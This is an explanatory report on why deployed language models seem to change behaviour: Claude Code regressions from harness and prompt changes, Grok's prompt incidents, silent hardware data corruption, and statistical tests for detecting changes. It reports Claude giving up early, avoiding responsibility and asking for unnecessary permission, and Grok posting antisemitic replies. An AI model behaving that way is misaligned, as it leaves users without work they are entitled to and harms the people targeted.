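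The second change caused the forgetfulness. Claude Code normally sends the model's earlier reasoning back with every request, so the model has a record of why it edited a file or ran a tool. The API caches text it has already processed but discards the cache after a period without use. When someone returned to a session after an hour, the model therefore had to process the whole conversation again, which counted against the user's allowance. In an extreme case, with 900,000 tokens in the context, one message could use up a significant part of that allowance, as Boris Cherny of the Claude Code team explained in a discussion described in InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints*.

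Anthropic's remedy, released on March 26, was meant to delete old reasoning once, when the user came back. Because of the bug, each later request in the session also made the API discard all but the latest block of reasoning. Suppose the model had decided to leave a configuration file alone because another program depended on it. A turn or two later, the context might still contain the list of edits but not the reason for avoiding that file, and the model could change it. If the user sent a message while the model was using a tool, even the reasoning behind the current step disappeared.

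The bug also made sessions use more computation. This kind of cache can reuse text only up to the first point where the new request differs from the old one. Claude Code kept deleting earlier passages, so its requests kept missing the cache. Anthropic believes this explains why some users reached their usage limits sooner than expected, which had seemed to be a separate problem.

The harness had changed which text was kept from one step to the next. The weights and the API could still use earlier reasoning, and the API followed the instruction it received. A developer whose own program sent the full history would have seen no forgetfulness from the same model.

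The third change was the April 16 system-prompt instruction on length. Opus 4.7 tends to write a lot, which according to Anthropic makes it better at hard problems but uses more tokens. The instruction limited the text between tool calls to 25 words. This text is partly for the user, but the model also reads it at later steps, so a strict limit may remove useful working notes. Anthropic wrote the instruction while preparing for Opus 4.7, but it also reached users of Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6.

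During the investigation, engineers removed lines from the system prompt to measure the effect of each, a method called ablation. One evaluation showed the 3% drop. Across several evaluations, an occasional low score can be expected by chance, and establishing a 3% difference takes a large test. However, the drop appeared for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, which makes chance a less likely explanation.

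### Why staff and tests missed them

Many Anthropic employees used Claude Code every day, but often in a version built for testing new features. Two unrelated experiments also made the memory bug hard to reproduce. One ran only on internal servers. The other changed how Claude Code displayed reasoning, which suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions, even when staff tested the public version.

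The bug passed human and automated code reviews and several kinds of software test. To catch it, testers would have had to leave a session idle for more than an hour and then continue it for several turns. Anthropic calls this a corner case, but it was ordinary use for some customers. Willison had 11 such sessions open when he read the postmortem, and estimated that he spent more time in old sessions than in new ones. Once engineers began looking for the bug, they took more than a week to find and confirm the cause.

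After the 2025 incident, Anthropic had promised to run quality evaluations continuously on its production systems. Such tests can catch a bad server, but they would have missed the memory bug if they sent complete conversations straight to the API. Tests can find a fault in the harness only if they go through the same version that customers use.

The timing again made the causes hard to identify. Lower effort lasted from March 4 to April 7, the memory bug from March 26 to April 10, and the length instruction from April 16 to April 20. Someone who kept the default settings and often returned to old sessions could have seen two declines, two improvements and then another decline. A colleague who chose high effort and always started new sessions would have noticed nothing until April 16. A chart of all complaints would combine these experiences into what looked like one long, uneven decline.

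These dates also leave some complaints unexplained. From April 11 to 15, none of the three problems should have affected an up-to-date copy of Claude Code, but Fortune (2026) reported continuing complaints on April 14. Its sources may have been describing earlier weeks or using a version without the fix.

Stella Laurenzo, a director of AI at the chipmaker AMD, argued that Claude Code had become less effective since around February. She analysed 6,852 session files and 234,760 tool calls and found that Claude had shifted from reading files first to editing them first. According to TechRadar, she also found that cases of Claude giving up early, avoiding responsibility or asking for unnecessary permission rose from none in early March to about ten a day afterwards.

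Laurenzo's logs are better evidence than scattered anecdotes, but they come from one team, whose tasks may have changed too. Her finding that reasoning had become shorter is especially hard to interpret. Cherny, writing on Hacker News as bcherny, replied that Claude Code had started to hide reasoning from the screen and that saved transcripts therefore no longer contained it, so an analyst could wrongly conclude that the model was reasoning less. He also named two real changes. On February 9, with the launch of Opus 4.6, Anthropic had begun to let the model choose how long to reason, and in early March it had lowered the default effort. The later postmortem lists only the lower default effort as a cause.

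### Why users distrusted the explanations

Anthropic had announced the lower effort setting in a dialog box and in its changelog. One developer who replied to Cherny still missed it until output quality collapsed, and estimated having lost perhaps a day's work. Before the postmortem appeared, company representatives had mostly attributed the decline to deliberate changes to speed and token use. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code’s monthlong decline*, reports that some users felt "gaslit" by communications that implied nothing was wrong. A software executive pointed out to LeadDev that the postmortem came out about seven weeks after the first change.

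Many users suspected that Anthropic had made Claude worse because it was short of computing power. The company told Nolan that demand had stretched its infrastructure, particularly at peak hours, but it has repeatedly denied degrading its models on purpose. In 2025 it said that it never reduces quality because of demand, time of day or server load.

That denial is easier to accept for some of the changes than for others. Nobody would plan a bug that deletes the model's reasoning and also makes requests more expensive. With the effort setting, however, Anthropic knowingly accepted slightly worse results in exchange for speed and lower token use. The statement "we never intentionally degrade our models" can still be true if "models" means the weights, but a customer who gets a worse answer from Claude Code has little reason to care. Some people also doubted the stated motive for clearing old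 reasoning, and one commenter quoted by InfoQ called latency "a convenient excuse" for cutting costs. The postmortem can't settle that question, because it is much better evidence of which changes harmed the answers than of why Anthropic made them.

Outside estimates of the damage varied widely. Dave Kennedy, who runs the security firm TrustedSec, said his team had measured a 47% drop in code quality, based on defects, security problems and completed tasks. That figure isn't directly comparable with Anthropic's 3%, which covers one instruction and one evaluation. Nolan also cites tests by the security company Veracode, in which Opus 4.7 introduced a vulnerability in 52% of coding tasks, compared with 51% for Opus 4.1 and 50% for Sonnet 4.5. These are small differences between different models, so they are poor evidence that Claude Code declined in March.

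InfoQ adds two claims from Reddit that Anthropic's account doesn't address. Some users said that Claude Code passed tasks to the smaller Haiku model more often than they expected, which would mean that different weights handled those tasks while the model selected on the screen stayed the same. Another user said that instructions to be brief remained in the system prompt after the announced reversal. This user had written a workaround that improved the output, and InfoQ treats the improvement as support for Anthropic's diagnosis. But the workaround also made the model reread its sources and check its work, which might help under any system prompt.

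### What Anthropic changed

In 2025, Anthropic developed evaluations that better distinguish working from broken software, and added tests for unexpected characters. It also promised better tools for investigating user reports without weakening privacy.

After the 2026 incident, Anthropic said that more employees would use the exact public version of Claude Code. It now plans to run a broad set of evaluations on each model for every change to the system prompt, and to keep instructions meant for one model from reaching others. It will also test changes that might reduce intelligence for longer and release them gradually. Anthropic also tested its automated code reviewer on the faulty code. Opus 4.7 found the memory bug when it had access to all the relevant repositories, while Opus 4.6 did not.

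A gradual release helps only if the company compares customers who have the change with similar customers who don't. Otherwise, the release can produce the same confusing mix of complaints as before.

### The Grok prompts

The line in Anthropic's system prompt made Claude a little worse at coding. Grok, the chatbot that answers posts on the social network X, changed its behaviour much more when xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, altered its prompt.

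On May 14, 2025, someone changed Grok's prompt without authorisation, and Grok began to write about "white genocide" in South Africa. xAI said in a statement quoted by IT-Online that the change directed the bot to give a specific response on a political topic. The person responsible had bypassed the company's review process, according to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*. xAI had given a similar explanation for an incident in February (The Decoder, 2025). After the May incident, it promised to publish its system prompts, tighten its reviews and have staff watch for problems around the clock.

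On July 7, 2025, an update to code outside the model brought outdated instructions for xAI's Grok chatbot back into use. Over the next 16 hours, Grok posted antisemitic replies and praised Hitler. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) reproduces the lines that xAI identified as responsible through ablation. One told Grok to reflect the tone and context of the post it was answering. This could be harmless in a friendly thread, but it made Grok more extreme when the thread was extremist.

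xAI said the cause was "independent of the underlying language model", in a passage that Wccftech quotes. That is right about what changed, since the update altered the instructions. But how far a model will follow such instructions depends on its training, so the weights contributed to the result even though they were the same as the day before.

xAI's published prompts would not have revealed the cause. Willison found that one of the lines xAI blamed, about not being afraid to offend people, never appeared in the history of those prompts. xAI updated the published prompts by hand, and Willison recommended publishing each new prompt automatically.

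The July incident also changed what Grok could find on the web. When users asked the newer Grok 4 for its surname, it searched the web and found a viral meme in which Grok had called itself "MechaHitler", according to an xAI statement that Willison (2025) quotes. xAI changed the prompt again to deal with this.

### Signs of a software cause

A software problem usually affects only requests that use a particular version, route or setting. The memory bug affected particular versions of Claude Code, and Anthropic fixed it in version 2.1.101, so two people using the same model could get different results if only one had installed the update. During the misrouting in August 2025, someone who moved a failing Sonnet 4 task to Google's Vertex AI would probably have seen it work again, because misrouting affected fewer than 0.0004% of requests there. The effect of the lower default effort was the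 easiest to test, because a user could set the effort back to high and repeat the task in a new session.

Sending a question directly to the API removes Claude Code's system prompt, tools and stored reasoning at once, so a better answer would suggest only that the problem is somewhere in the harness. Comparing two versions of Claude Code with the same model and settings narrows the search much further.

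Undoing the responsible change should bring back the old answers, but this test is less reliable when several faults overlap. After Anthropic restored high effort on April 7, a user with an old session still had the memory bug for another three days and might have concluded that effort had nothing to do with the decline. In September 2025, Anthropic stopped the wrong characters on the 2nd and began to fix the routing on the 4th, so a Sonnet 4 user who noticed an improvement that week couldn't tell which repair had caused it.

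Since earlier mistakes remain in the context, it is safer to test a repair on copies of a conversation saved before the trouble began.

When problems affect only requests sent through one route, the cause can be faulty hardware or faulty software. If every server with the same configuration gives the same poor answers, the configuration is the more likely cause. If only one of them does, engineers should test its hardware.

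## What does a hardware fault do to a model's answers?

A chip with a small defect can run for months, occasionally returning a wrong number without any error message, so it is harder to deal with than a chip that stops working, which the operator notices and replaces. Meta's *Mitigating the effects of silent data corruption at scale* (2021) describes a computation that sometimes gave the size of a compressed file as zero when the file wasn't empty. The software therefore never wrote the file to its database, and the first visible sign of trouble was missing data.

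When a language model runs on a chip that miscalculates, the wrong number is one of billions of intermediate results used to produce an answer. Its effect depends on which number is wrong, how far off it is and whether the error recurs.

### How a chip can be wrong without stopping

Some chips leave the factory with defects that testing missed, some have weak structures that fail early in use, and others wear out as electrical stress degrades their transistors and wiring. *LLM-PRISM* (Tyagi, Hukerikar and colleagues, 2026) describes how such damage affects a circuit. A point in the circuit may be stuck at 0 or 1, which does no harm when that is the correct value. A signal may also arrive slightly too late, but only at certain voltages or clock speeds. A permanent defect can therefore produce errors that come and go.

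Radiation can also cause transient faults in a chip with no defect. Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao (2026), in *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training*, consider silent errors from radiation comparatively rare at ground level.

Lei, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Safeguarding LLM Training at Scale*, examined a defective GPU at ByteDance. They repeated one matrix multiplication on it about 920,000 times. The correct result was −8.58 × 10^20, but the GPU occasionally returned a number near zero, a large number with the wrong sign, or infinity. When they scaled the input matrices up or down, the errors appeared only in certain ranges. They also ran a small training program on the GPU 50 times, and one run went wrong.

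A GPU can pass its tests at installation and still produce errors later. Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SDCs in the Wild*, studied 23 defective GPUs from ByteDance's clusters. Tests before deployment caught only a quarter of the cases, and 40% appeared after about a year of use. Once a GPU began to make errors, they usually became more frequent. According to the vendor's analysis, heavy computation gradually changes the electrical resistance of the circuits.

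### What error-correcting memory catches and misses

Memory errors are common. A 2009 study of Google's data centres, cited in Herault's *Partial Detectors*, found that 8% of memory modules had errors each year. Servers handle most of them with error-correcting memory, which stores a few extra check bits with each piece of data. The memory recalculates these bits when it reads the data back, and the pattern of mismatches shows which bit has flipped. The usual version can correct one flipped bit and detect two, but it can miss three or more.

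Error correction only ensures that a number comes out of memory as it went in. If an arithmetic circuit returns 0.7 when the answer is 0.5, the memory calculates check bits for 0.7 and protects the wrong value. Errors can also arise on unprotected paths between components, according to Altenbernd and colleagues. At ByteDance, the silent errors that Zheng and colleagues investigated came from faults in the circuits that compute. They ruled out memory as the source because error correction covered it.

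### How common are silent errors?

Hochschild, Turner and colleagues gave the name "mercurial cores" to processor cores that occasionally compute wrong results, in *Cores that don't count* (2021). Google and Facebook were both finding a few such cores per several thousand machines at the time. *Unix Tools and the FITO Category Mistake* (2026) puts the share of affected machines at Meta at about one in a thousand.

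For the accelerators that run AI models, Meta (2025) says that engineers had historically reduced soft errors, which are temporary bit flips, to one fault per million devices. Silent corruption now affects about one device in a thousand, according to a summary of Meta's post in ZenML's *LLMOps database*. The two rates aren't directly comparable, because the newer one also includes defects in the silicon. *Architecting for Hardware Diversity* (2026) reports that silent corruption was one of the new failure modes Meta's engineers had to resolve when they added a new type of GPU, AMD's MI350X, to the company's fleet.

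Large training runs show how often silent corruption occurs. Meta trained Llama 3 on 16,384 GPUs and had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, six of which it attributed to silent corruption. Google estimated one such event every week or two while training its Gemini models. Lei and colleagues found 18 incidents in 35 million GPU-hours, or one per 1.9 million. That rate would mean one incident every eight days on 10,000 GPUs, which is close to Google's estimate, and one every 28 years on a server with eight GPUs. But the average is misleading for any particular server, because all the faults were permanent and recurred on the same devices. All 18 incidents came from 13 GPUs, so most servers would never have an incident and a few would have many.

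None of these figures measures how often a chatbot answers wrongly, but they allow a rough upper limit on the effect of defective chips. If one chip in a thousand is defective and a provider splits its model over eight chips, about 0.8% of requests pass through a defective chip. Even if all those answers were useless, the overall success rate would fall by no more than 0.8 percentage points. With 32 chips per copy of the model, the limit would be about 3 points. Defective chips are therefore a poor explanation for a large decline that all users notice, but they could fully explain a decline seen by one user whose requests keep going to the same bad server.

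### What one flipped bit does to a number

Many models compute in float16, a format that stores each number in 16 bits. One bit s holds the sign, five bits hold an exponent e, and ten hold a fraction f. For ordinary numbers, the value is

x = (−1)^s × 2^(e − 15) × (1 + f/1024)

The number 0.5 has s = 0, e = 14 and f = 0. The exponent 14 is 01110 in binary. Flipping its top bit gives 11110, which is 30, so the value becomes 2^15, or 32,768. Flipping most of the other bits changes the value far less.

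| Bit flipped in 0.5 | New value |
|---|---|
| Lowest fraction bit | about 0.5005 |
| Highest fraction bit | 0.75 |
| Lowest exponent bit | 1 |
| Top exponent bit | 32,768 |
| Sign bit | −0.5 |

*TrainSDC* (Xia, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gives the general rule for a related format, bfloat16. Changing exponent bit j, counted from 0, from 0 to 1 multiplies the number by 2^(2^j), and changing it from 1 to 0 divides the number by the same factor. The rule also applies in float16, as long as the values before and after the flip are both ordinary numbers. In float16 the top exponent bit is j = 4, so the factor is 65,536. Every float16 number smaller than 2 in size has a 0 there, and nearly all of a model's weights are that small, so flipping this bit usually makes a weight very large. In bfloat16 the top exponent bit is j = 7, and the factor is about 3.4 × 10^38.

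A model's layers add up thousands of products, so an error of 0.0005 in one of them barely changes the total, while an error of 32,768 changes it a lot. Models also regularly divide each token's vector by its root mean square, a measure of the typical size of the numbers in it. In a vector of 3,072 numbers that are all close to 1, a single value of 32,768 raises the root mean square from 1 to about 591. After the division, the other 3,071 numbers are about 0.002 each, and most of what they encoded has little influence on the next step.

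### What happens when researchers flip bits in a running model

Waiting for a real chip to fail at a known place is impractical, so researchers inject faults through software. Huang, Di and Li (2026), in *Not All Errors Are Equal*, did this with Microsoft's Phi-3.5-mini, Google's Gemma 7B and a 7-billion-weight chat model from DeepSeek. In each trial they flipped one bit and let the model answer with a fixed token-selection rule, so that only the fault could change the answer. They flipped the bit in an intermediate result to imitate a computation fault, or in a stored weight to imitate a memory fault. They did this ten times for every question in thirteen tests of reasoning, languages, maths and programming.

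The largest drops in accuracy, averaged over the three models, were 4.25 percentage points on multiple-choice tasks and 5.01 on tasks where the model writes out a solution. Accuracy fell from 83.7% to 79.5% on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, and from 42.4% to 37.4% on HumanEval, a programming test.

Both losses came from faults during the computation of the first token. In a multiple-choice test, that token is usually the answer, so a later fault hardly matters. In a longer answer, a fault in an early step was harder to recover from than one in a later step, though some later tokens were also sensitive. When the researchers injected faults at various points in the solution to one maths problem, most had no effect, but faults at two points reduced accuracy by up to 10%. The researchers suspect that such tokens hold information the reasoning depends on, such as a number the model is about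 to use.

Faults in the last three or four of a model's roughly 30 layers did slightly more damage than faults in earlier layers, because few calculations remained to dampen the error. On a set of science questions, Phi scored between 81.3% and 82.2% with faults in its first 29 layers and just over 80% with faults in its last three.

A fault's effect also depends on how long it lasts. A computation fault affects one pass through the model. If the model still picks the same token, the rest of the answer usually continues as before, though a damaged intermediate result may remain in the cache. A memory fault can damage a weight, which the model then uses in every later pass. When Huang and colleagues injected faults while the models were processing the HumanEval prompts, average accuracy was 40.2% after a computation fault and 38.2% after a memory fault. On a real server, the damaged weight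 would remain until someone reloaded the model, and it could affect every request until then.

These averages combine many harmless flips with a few that ruin the answer. Flipping only the top exponent bit while Phi was reading BoolQ questions lowered its accuracy from 84% to 62.8%. Flips of the other bits gave scores between 80% and 93%. A random flip hits the top exponent bit one time in 16, which by itself would lower the average by about 1.3 points. Huang and colleagues measured almost exactly that loss for random computation faults at this stage, so flips of the top exponent bit seem to account for nearly all the loss in this setting.

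The DeepSeek model sometimes switched from English to Chinese, the two main languages in its training data. A user could easily mistake this for a new default setting. Language switching can also happen without bad hardware. In 2025, a misconfiguration at Anthropic put Thai into English answers.

These results describe what happens after a fault has occurred, not how often faults occur, so a 5-point loss in the experiment doesn't mean that users of a service lose 5 points. The models date from 2023 and 2024 and are small by current standards. A larger Phi model, built as a mixture of experts, uses only part of its weights for each token. It was about as sensitive to computation faults as the smaller models but less sensitive to damaged weights, because many of the damaged weights were not in use.

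Error-correcting memory would have repaired a single flipped bit in a weight, and would normally detect two flips and raise an alarm, so the memory results apply mainly to hardware without full protection. Two flips in the same weight did more damage than one. Phi's average score over all thirteen tests was 61.9% after a double flip and 64.0% after a single one.

Real faults often change more than one bit. *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* (2026) simulated faults in the individual logic gates of a GPU, using more than three million hours of computing time. Single-bit flips made up a minority of the resulting errors. Others turned a number into zero, infinity or NaN ("not a number", the result of an undefined operation such as infinity minus infinity), and errors often affected regularly spaced groups of values. The single-flip experiments could therefore understate or overstate the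 effects of real faults, because a NaN spreads to almost every calculation that uses it, while a zero in place of a very small number may change nothing.

### When the fault occurs during training

If a defective chip produces a wrong number during training, the error can end up in the weights, which the developer then copies to every server. One defective chip can thus affect answers that thousands of working chips compute, and users could not tell the damage from the intended effects of an update.

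In *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (2025), Ma, Pei and colleagues studied 15 servers that a cloud provider had withdrawn because of silent errors. They paired each one with a healthy server and trained the same model on both, with the same data in the same order. The healthy servers all produced bit-for-bit identical results, so any difference within a pair came from the defective server.

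When the researchers trained models from scratch, the loss curves from all the defective servers looked identical to the healthy server's, but the weights moved further and further apart. The researchers then fine-tuned an existing model, Mistral-7B, on six sets of multiple-choice questions. On one set, OpenBookQA, the healthy server's version got 83.8% right and the defective servers' versions got 83.4% to 87.1%. Many of the defective servers' versions gave a different answer from the healthy version on 14% to 17% of the questions. By comparison, shuffling the training data differently on a healthy server changed 18.7% of the answers. Most of these faults had therefore produced a different model that was about as good.

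One server was an exception. When it fine-tuned a model on a reading-comprehension task, the loss jumped near the end and the finished model scored 0%. It produced normal models on other tasks. A follow-up study on defective hardware, *Connecting the Impact of Silent Data Corruption With Different Training Characteristics*, also found that the damage depends strongly on how stable the training is.

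Tyagi and colleagues, from Nvidia, the University of Rochester and Duke University, tested permanent defects on a larger scale. They simulated defects in the circuits of Nvidia's H100 GPU, recorded more than 6,000 error patterns, and reproduced such patterns in 7,664 complete training runs of two small GPT-2 models. One of the 16 GPUs in each run was faulty. Depending on the configuration, 57% to 76% of the runs ended with a perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, within 1% of the fault-free baseline. Faults in up to 1% of training steps had no measurable effect on perplexity, but damage appeared when they occurred in 5% or more.

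Some of the other runs crashed, and some finished without any alarm but produced a worse model. In runs that the researchers call "gradual drift", the loss and perplexity looked normal, but the models did worse on tests of predicting missing words and resolving ambiguous pronouns. These lower scores are harder to interpret than a crash because changing the random seed can also alter many answers, as Ma and colleagues found.

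Number format affects whether a fault stays hidden. Tyagi and colleagues rank the 8-bit format FP8 as the most resilient, followed by bfloat16 and float16, because the FP8 training runs that didn't crash differed least from normal. But 41.9% of the smaller model's FP8 runs crashed, against 16.7% in float16, so float16 had the larger share of undamaged runs. Huang and colleagues, who studied models that had already been trained, found float16 more robust than bfloat16. If the concern is unnoticed changes, a crash during training is the better outcome, because it leaves no finished model to release.

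The errors that disrupt training most at first don't necessarily have the largest lasting effect. Xia and colleagues injected faults into different parts of small models during training. Errors in the calculations that determine which earlier tokens the model attends to caused only small jumps in the loss at first, but left the largest deviation at the end. Errors in several other parts caused bigger jumps, which later training mostly repaired.

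Developers who see something odd often blame their code. Zheng and colleagues describe a ByteDance training job whose loss spiked. Engineers restarted it from the same checkpoint (a saved copy of the weights), and the loss spiked again. The third and fourth attempts went well, but several later ones spiked at different steps. A software bug would typically cause a failure at the same point each time, so the engineers began to suspect the hardware and eventually found a defective GPU. In other cases, they spent days or weeks looking for a software bug that didn't exist.

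Standard stress tests missed more than 60% of the defective GPUs in that study. Lei and colleagues, also working with ByteDance, report that Nvidia's diagnostic suite misses about 30%. Passing a test is therefore weak evidence that a GPU is healthy. Ma and colleagues and Tyagi and colleagues both trained their models for research, and neither study shows that this kind of damage has reached a product.

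### Healthy chips that round differently

Two chips can give different results without either being defective, because they may add the same numbers in a different order. Above 2,048, float16 can represent only even numbers. If one chip adds 1 to 2,048, the exact result is 2,049, which the format's rules require it to round back to 2,048. Adding another 1 has the same effect. If the other chip adds the two 1s first and then adds 2,048, it gets 2,050.

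The type of chip and the routine the software chooses can affect this order, as can the batch size. A fleet with several generations of hardware may therefore give slightly different answers even if no device is faulty. This could also happen with the older machines in OpenAI's Codex fleet. As with quantization, the difference matters most when two tokens have almost the same score.

Size helps to distinguish rounding from corruption, up to a point. Rounding a number to bfloat16 changes it by at most about 0.4%, while a flipped exponent bit at least halves or doubles it. But a flip in a low fraction bit looks just like rounding, and rounding errors can also build up over a long calculation. This causes trouble for a traditional check on matrix multiplication. If C = AB, then the row sums of C should equal A multiplied by the row sums of B:

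C·1 = A(B·1)

where 1 is a column of ones. With low-precision numbers, the two sides often differ even on a healthy chip. Lei and colleagues therefore built a system that carries out a more precise version of this check during training, and uses it only to pick out suspicious calculations. The system later repeats those calculations and compares the results bit by bit. It slowed training by 0.86%.

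Such an exact comparison works only if the program, the input and the order of operations are the same. Ma and colleagues met this condition by fixing the order of instructions. Comparisons between an old GPU and a new one, or between a quiet hour and a busy one, generally don't meet it. Even when chips agree, the answer may be wrong, because a software fault such as Anthropic's top-k bug can make healthy chips produce the same wrong result.

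### Must a fault produce gibberish?

A model can still write fluently after a hardware fault, so fluency doesn't rule out a fault when a model's personality changes. In the injection studies, most bit flips had no visible effect, and the DeepSeek model changed language. Most of the models that Ma and colleagues fine-tuned on defective servers answered multiple-choice questions as well as the model fine-tuned on a healthy server, although they chose different answers.

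A fault could also change the tone of a single conversation. Suppose a single chip error replaces "can" with "can't" near the start of a reply. The model may then write a fluent explanation of why it is refusing, and later turns may build on that refusal.

Random errors on one server are unlikely to make a model more flattering or less willing to help for all users, because thousands of conversations would have to change in the same way. Lu and colleagues changed models' manner by altering their activations, but they first measured which direction to push them. A defect would have to push consistently in such a direction by accident, and even then it would affect only the requests that passed through that chip. A fault during training could affect all users, but the errors would still have to favour one trait consistently while leaving the model otherwise intact.

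This argument relies on how models work, because direct measurements are missing. Huang and colleagues recorded whether answers were correct. Ma and colleagues measured losses, weights and test answers, and Tyagi and colleagues measured perplexity and test scores. None of these measures would detect that a model had become ruder if it still got its answers right. *Silent Errors in Large-Scale LLM Training*, an Nvidia talk abstract from @Scale, calls the effect of silent corruption on large-scale training and inference "poorly understood". To test for a change of character, researchers would have to inject realistic faults during long conversations, rate the replies for tone, flattery and refusals, and compare the ratings with those from repeated fault-free runs.

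## How can one tell that behaviour has changed at all?

Suppose a developer gives a model the same 100 questions in May and in June, and its score falls from 80 to 77. The model may have changed, but an unchanged model could also score differently the second time. If an unchanged model has an 80% chance of solving each question on each attempt, its second score will be at least 3 points lower about one time in three. If it always solves the same 80 questions, even a one-point drop would show that something had changed. Real models fall between these extremes, so a tester has to measure how much the score varies while nothing changes.

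### Why an unchanged system varies

Part of this variation comes from random token selection, which a temperature of zero removes. Answers can still differ at zero because rounding makes a total depend on the order in which the numbers are added, as with the float16 sum that came to either 2,048 or 2,050.

When a user sends the same request twice, the order of the additions usually changes because of other people's requests. Serving software splits long sums into blocks that the chip adds in parallel, and it may split them differently for different batch sizes, as LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) explains. In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), Horace He and colleagues at the AI company Thinking Machines Lab conclude that the main cause is the varying load on the server, which changes the batch size, and that it affects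 CPUs and TPUs as well as GPUs. They reject many engineers' explanation that the order changes because the chip's parallel units can finish unpredictably. In passages that Willison quotes, they point out that a typical pass through a language model contains no additions whose order depends on which unit finishes first.

He's team requested 1,000 answers to one prompt from Qwen3-235B at temperature zero and got 80 different texts, according to *The Unseen Variable*. They then switched to numerical routines that add in the same order whatever the batch size, and all 1,000 answers were identical. This is strong evidence for their explanation, although it comes from one model and one prompt. The new routines make matrix multiplication about 20% slower, and their results still depend on the type of chip, according to *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures*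 (2026).

Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, varied the chips as well. They ran four models with 7 or 8 billion weights at a temperature of zero in 12 configurations, combining two types of Nvidia GPU, two or four GPUs, and three batch sizes. Two of the models were reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer. On AIME'24, a set of 30 competition maths problems, one reasoning model's accuracy in bfloat16 had a standard deviation of 9.15 percentage points across the configurations, so its best and worst scores must have been at least 17 points apart. The length of its answers to the same problem also varied, with an average standard deviation of about 9,000 tokens. In 32-bit arithmetic, both standard deviations fell to zero.

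As with quantization, the differences start where the two most probable tokens are almost tied. In one of the paper's examples, "have" had a probability of 46.65% and "know" 46.64%. Under another configuration, "know" had 49.75% and "have" 43.91%. On MATH500, a set of 500 maths problems, over 90% of the same model's answers diverged at some point in bfloat16, compared with 2.2% in 32-bit arithmetic.

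Scores vary much more on small tests. One AIME problem is worth 3.3 points, so a few different answers move the score a lot. On the larger MATH500, the model's accuracy had a standard deviation of only 1.04 points. Averaging repeated attempts also reduces the variation. When Yuan and colleagues sampled answers at a temperature of 0.7 and averaged 64 attempts at each AIME problem, the model's standard deviation across configurations was 0.4 points. They attribute most of this remaining variation to rounding, but it was slightly higher in 32-bit arithmetic, at 0.7 points, so random token selection probably accounts for much of it.

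A single changed answer is therefore no evidence of an update, even at a temperature of zero. A difference between two sets of answers can be evidence of one if it is larger than the difference expected between two sets from an unchanged system.

### How many questions a comparison needs

Small declines take surprisingly large tests to detect. Let p₁ be the old version's success rate and p₂ the new one's. If each version answers its own random set of questions, the number of questions it needs is about

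n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5% when nothing has changed. The 0.84 gives the test a power of 80%, so it detects a real decline of this size four times out of five. For a fall from 80% to 77%, the formula gives about 2,900 questions per version. With 100 questions per version, the test would detect the fall only about 8% of the time. Halving the decline to 1.5 points raises the requirement to about 11,500, because the difference is squared in the formula. A small evaluation would usually miss a drop as small as the 3% that Anthropic traced to its length instruction.

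Giving both versions the same questions can reduce the number considerably. Some questions are harder than others, and with separate sets, one version may get more of the hard ones by chance. With a shared set, only questions on which the versions differ affect the comparison. Let b be the share that only the old version solves, and c the share that only the new version solves. Then

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [b + c − (b − c)²] / (b − c)²

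If 5% of questions are answered correctly only by the old version (b) and 2% only by the new version (c), the decline is still 3 points, but about 600 questions are enough to detect it. The test needs more questions if the model's answers vary a lot by chance. With b at 11.5% and c at 8.5%, it needs about 1,700. If success on a question with one version doesn't help predict success with the other, it needs the full 2,900. Asking each question several times and averaging the results removes some of the chance differences.

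Repeating questions can't replace asking varied ones. A hundred questions asked 30 times each produce 3,000 answers, which may be enough to show that the model has changed on those hundred but provide little evidence about the rest of its work. A tester who uses live requests gets more variety but has to reweight the requests when the mix of tasks shifts.

Running more tests produces more false alarms. If each test has a 5% chance of a false alarm, 20 independent benchmarks run on an unchanged model have a 64% chance of showing at least one "significant" change, and one test an hour would produce about 440 false alarms a year. Continuous monitoring therefore needs a much stricter threshold or a method that accounts for repeated testing.

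### What complaints can show

The number of complaints about a service depends on more than its failure rate. Suppose a service handles 10 million requests a day, fails on 5% of them, and one failure in 10,000 leads to a public complaint. That makes 50 complaints a day. If traffic grows by a fifth and a news story makes people twice as likely to post about a failure, the number rises to 120, although the failure rate is still 5%. With the old traffic and posting habits, a failure rate of 12% would also have produced 120 complaints, so one can't tell from the total alone whether the model has got worse. People's standards may also have risen, as the Chatbot Arena votes suggest.

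The content of a complaint can be much more informative. A saved English answer with Thai words in the middle shows that this failure happened at least once. It doesn't show how common the failure is or whether it is new, but an engineer can search earlier answers for the same thing. Complaints also cover situations that testers overlook. People who returned to old Claude Code sessions were running into the memory bug before Anthropic found it. A report is most useful if it includes the full prompt, the time, the product version and the settings, because engineers can then check whether the failures share any of these.

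A tester who uses requests from user complaints to check whether a model has got worse has to run both the current and the older snapshot on them, the same number of times, and compare only the new answers. Users submitted these requests because an attempt had failed, and some of those failures were bad luck. Suppose users submit 100 requests on which the current model failed, and last month's snapshot solves 80 of them. If both snapshots have an 80% chance of solving each request, the current one would also solve about 80 on a new attempt, so the older snapshot's result doesn't show a decline.

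### Comparing the text of answers

An outsider usually can't inspect a closed model's weights, but can send requests and compare the answers statistically. The model equality test of Gao and colleagues does this with samples of ordinary text from two dates. It measures how similar any two answers to the same prompt are by counting the positions at which they match. The difference between the dates is then

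D = average similarity(old, old) + average similarity(new, new) − 2 × average similarity(old, new)

If nothing has changed, an old answer should resemble a new one about as much as it resembles another old one, so D should be close to zero. This test doesn't require judging which answers are better, but it can't show whether a change matters.

The method also needs a lot of text. The standard version uses 25 prompts with 50-token answers, and each sampled answer shows only which tokens the model happened to pick.

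### Tracking log probabilities

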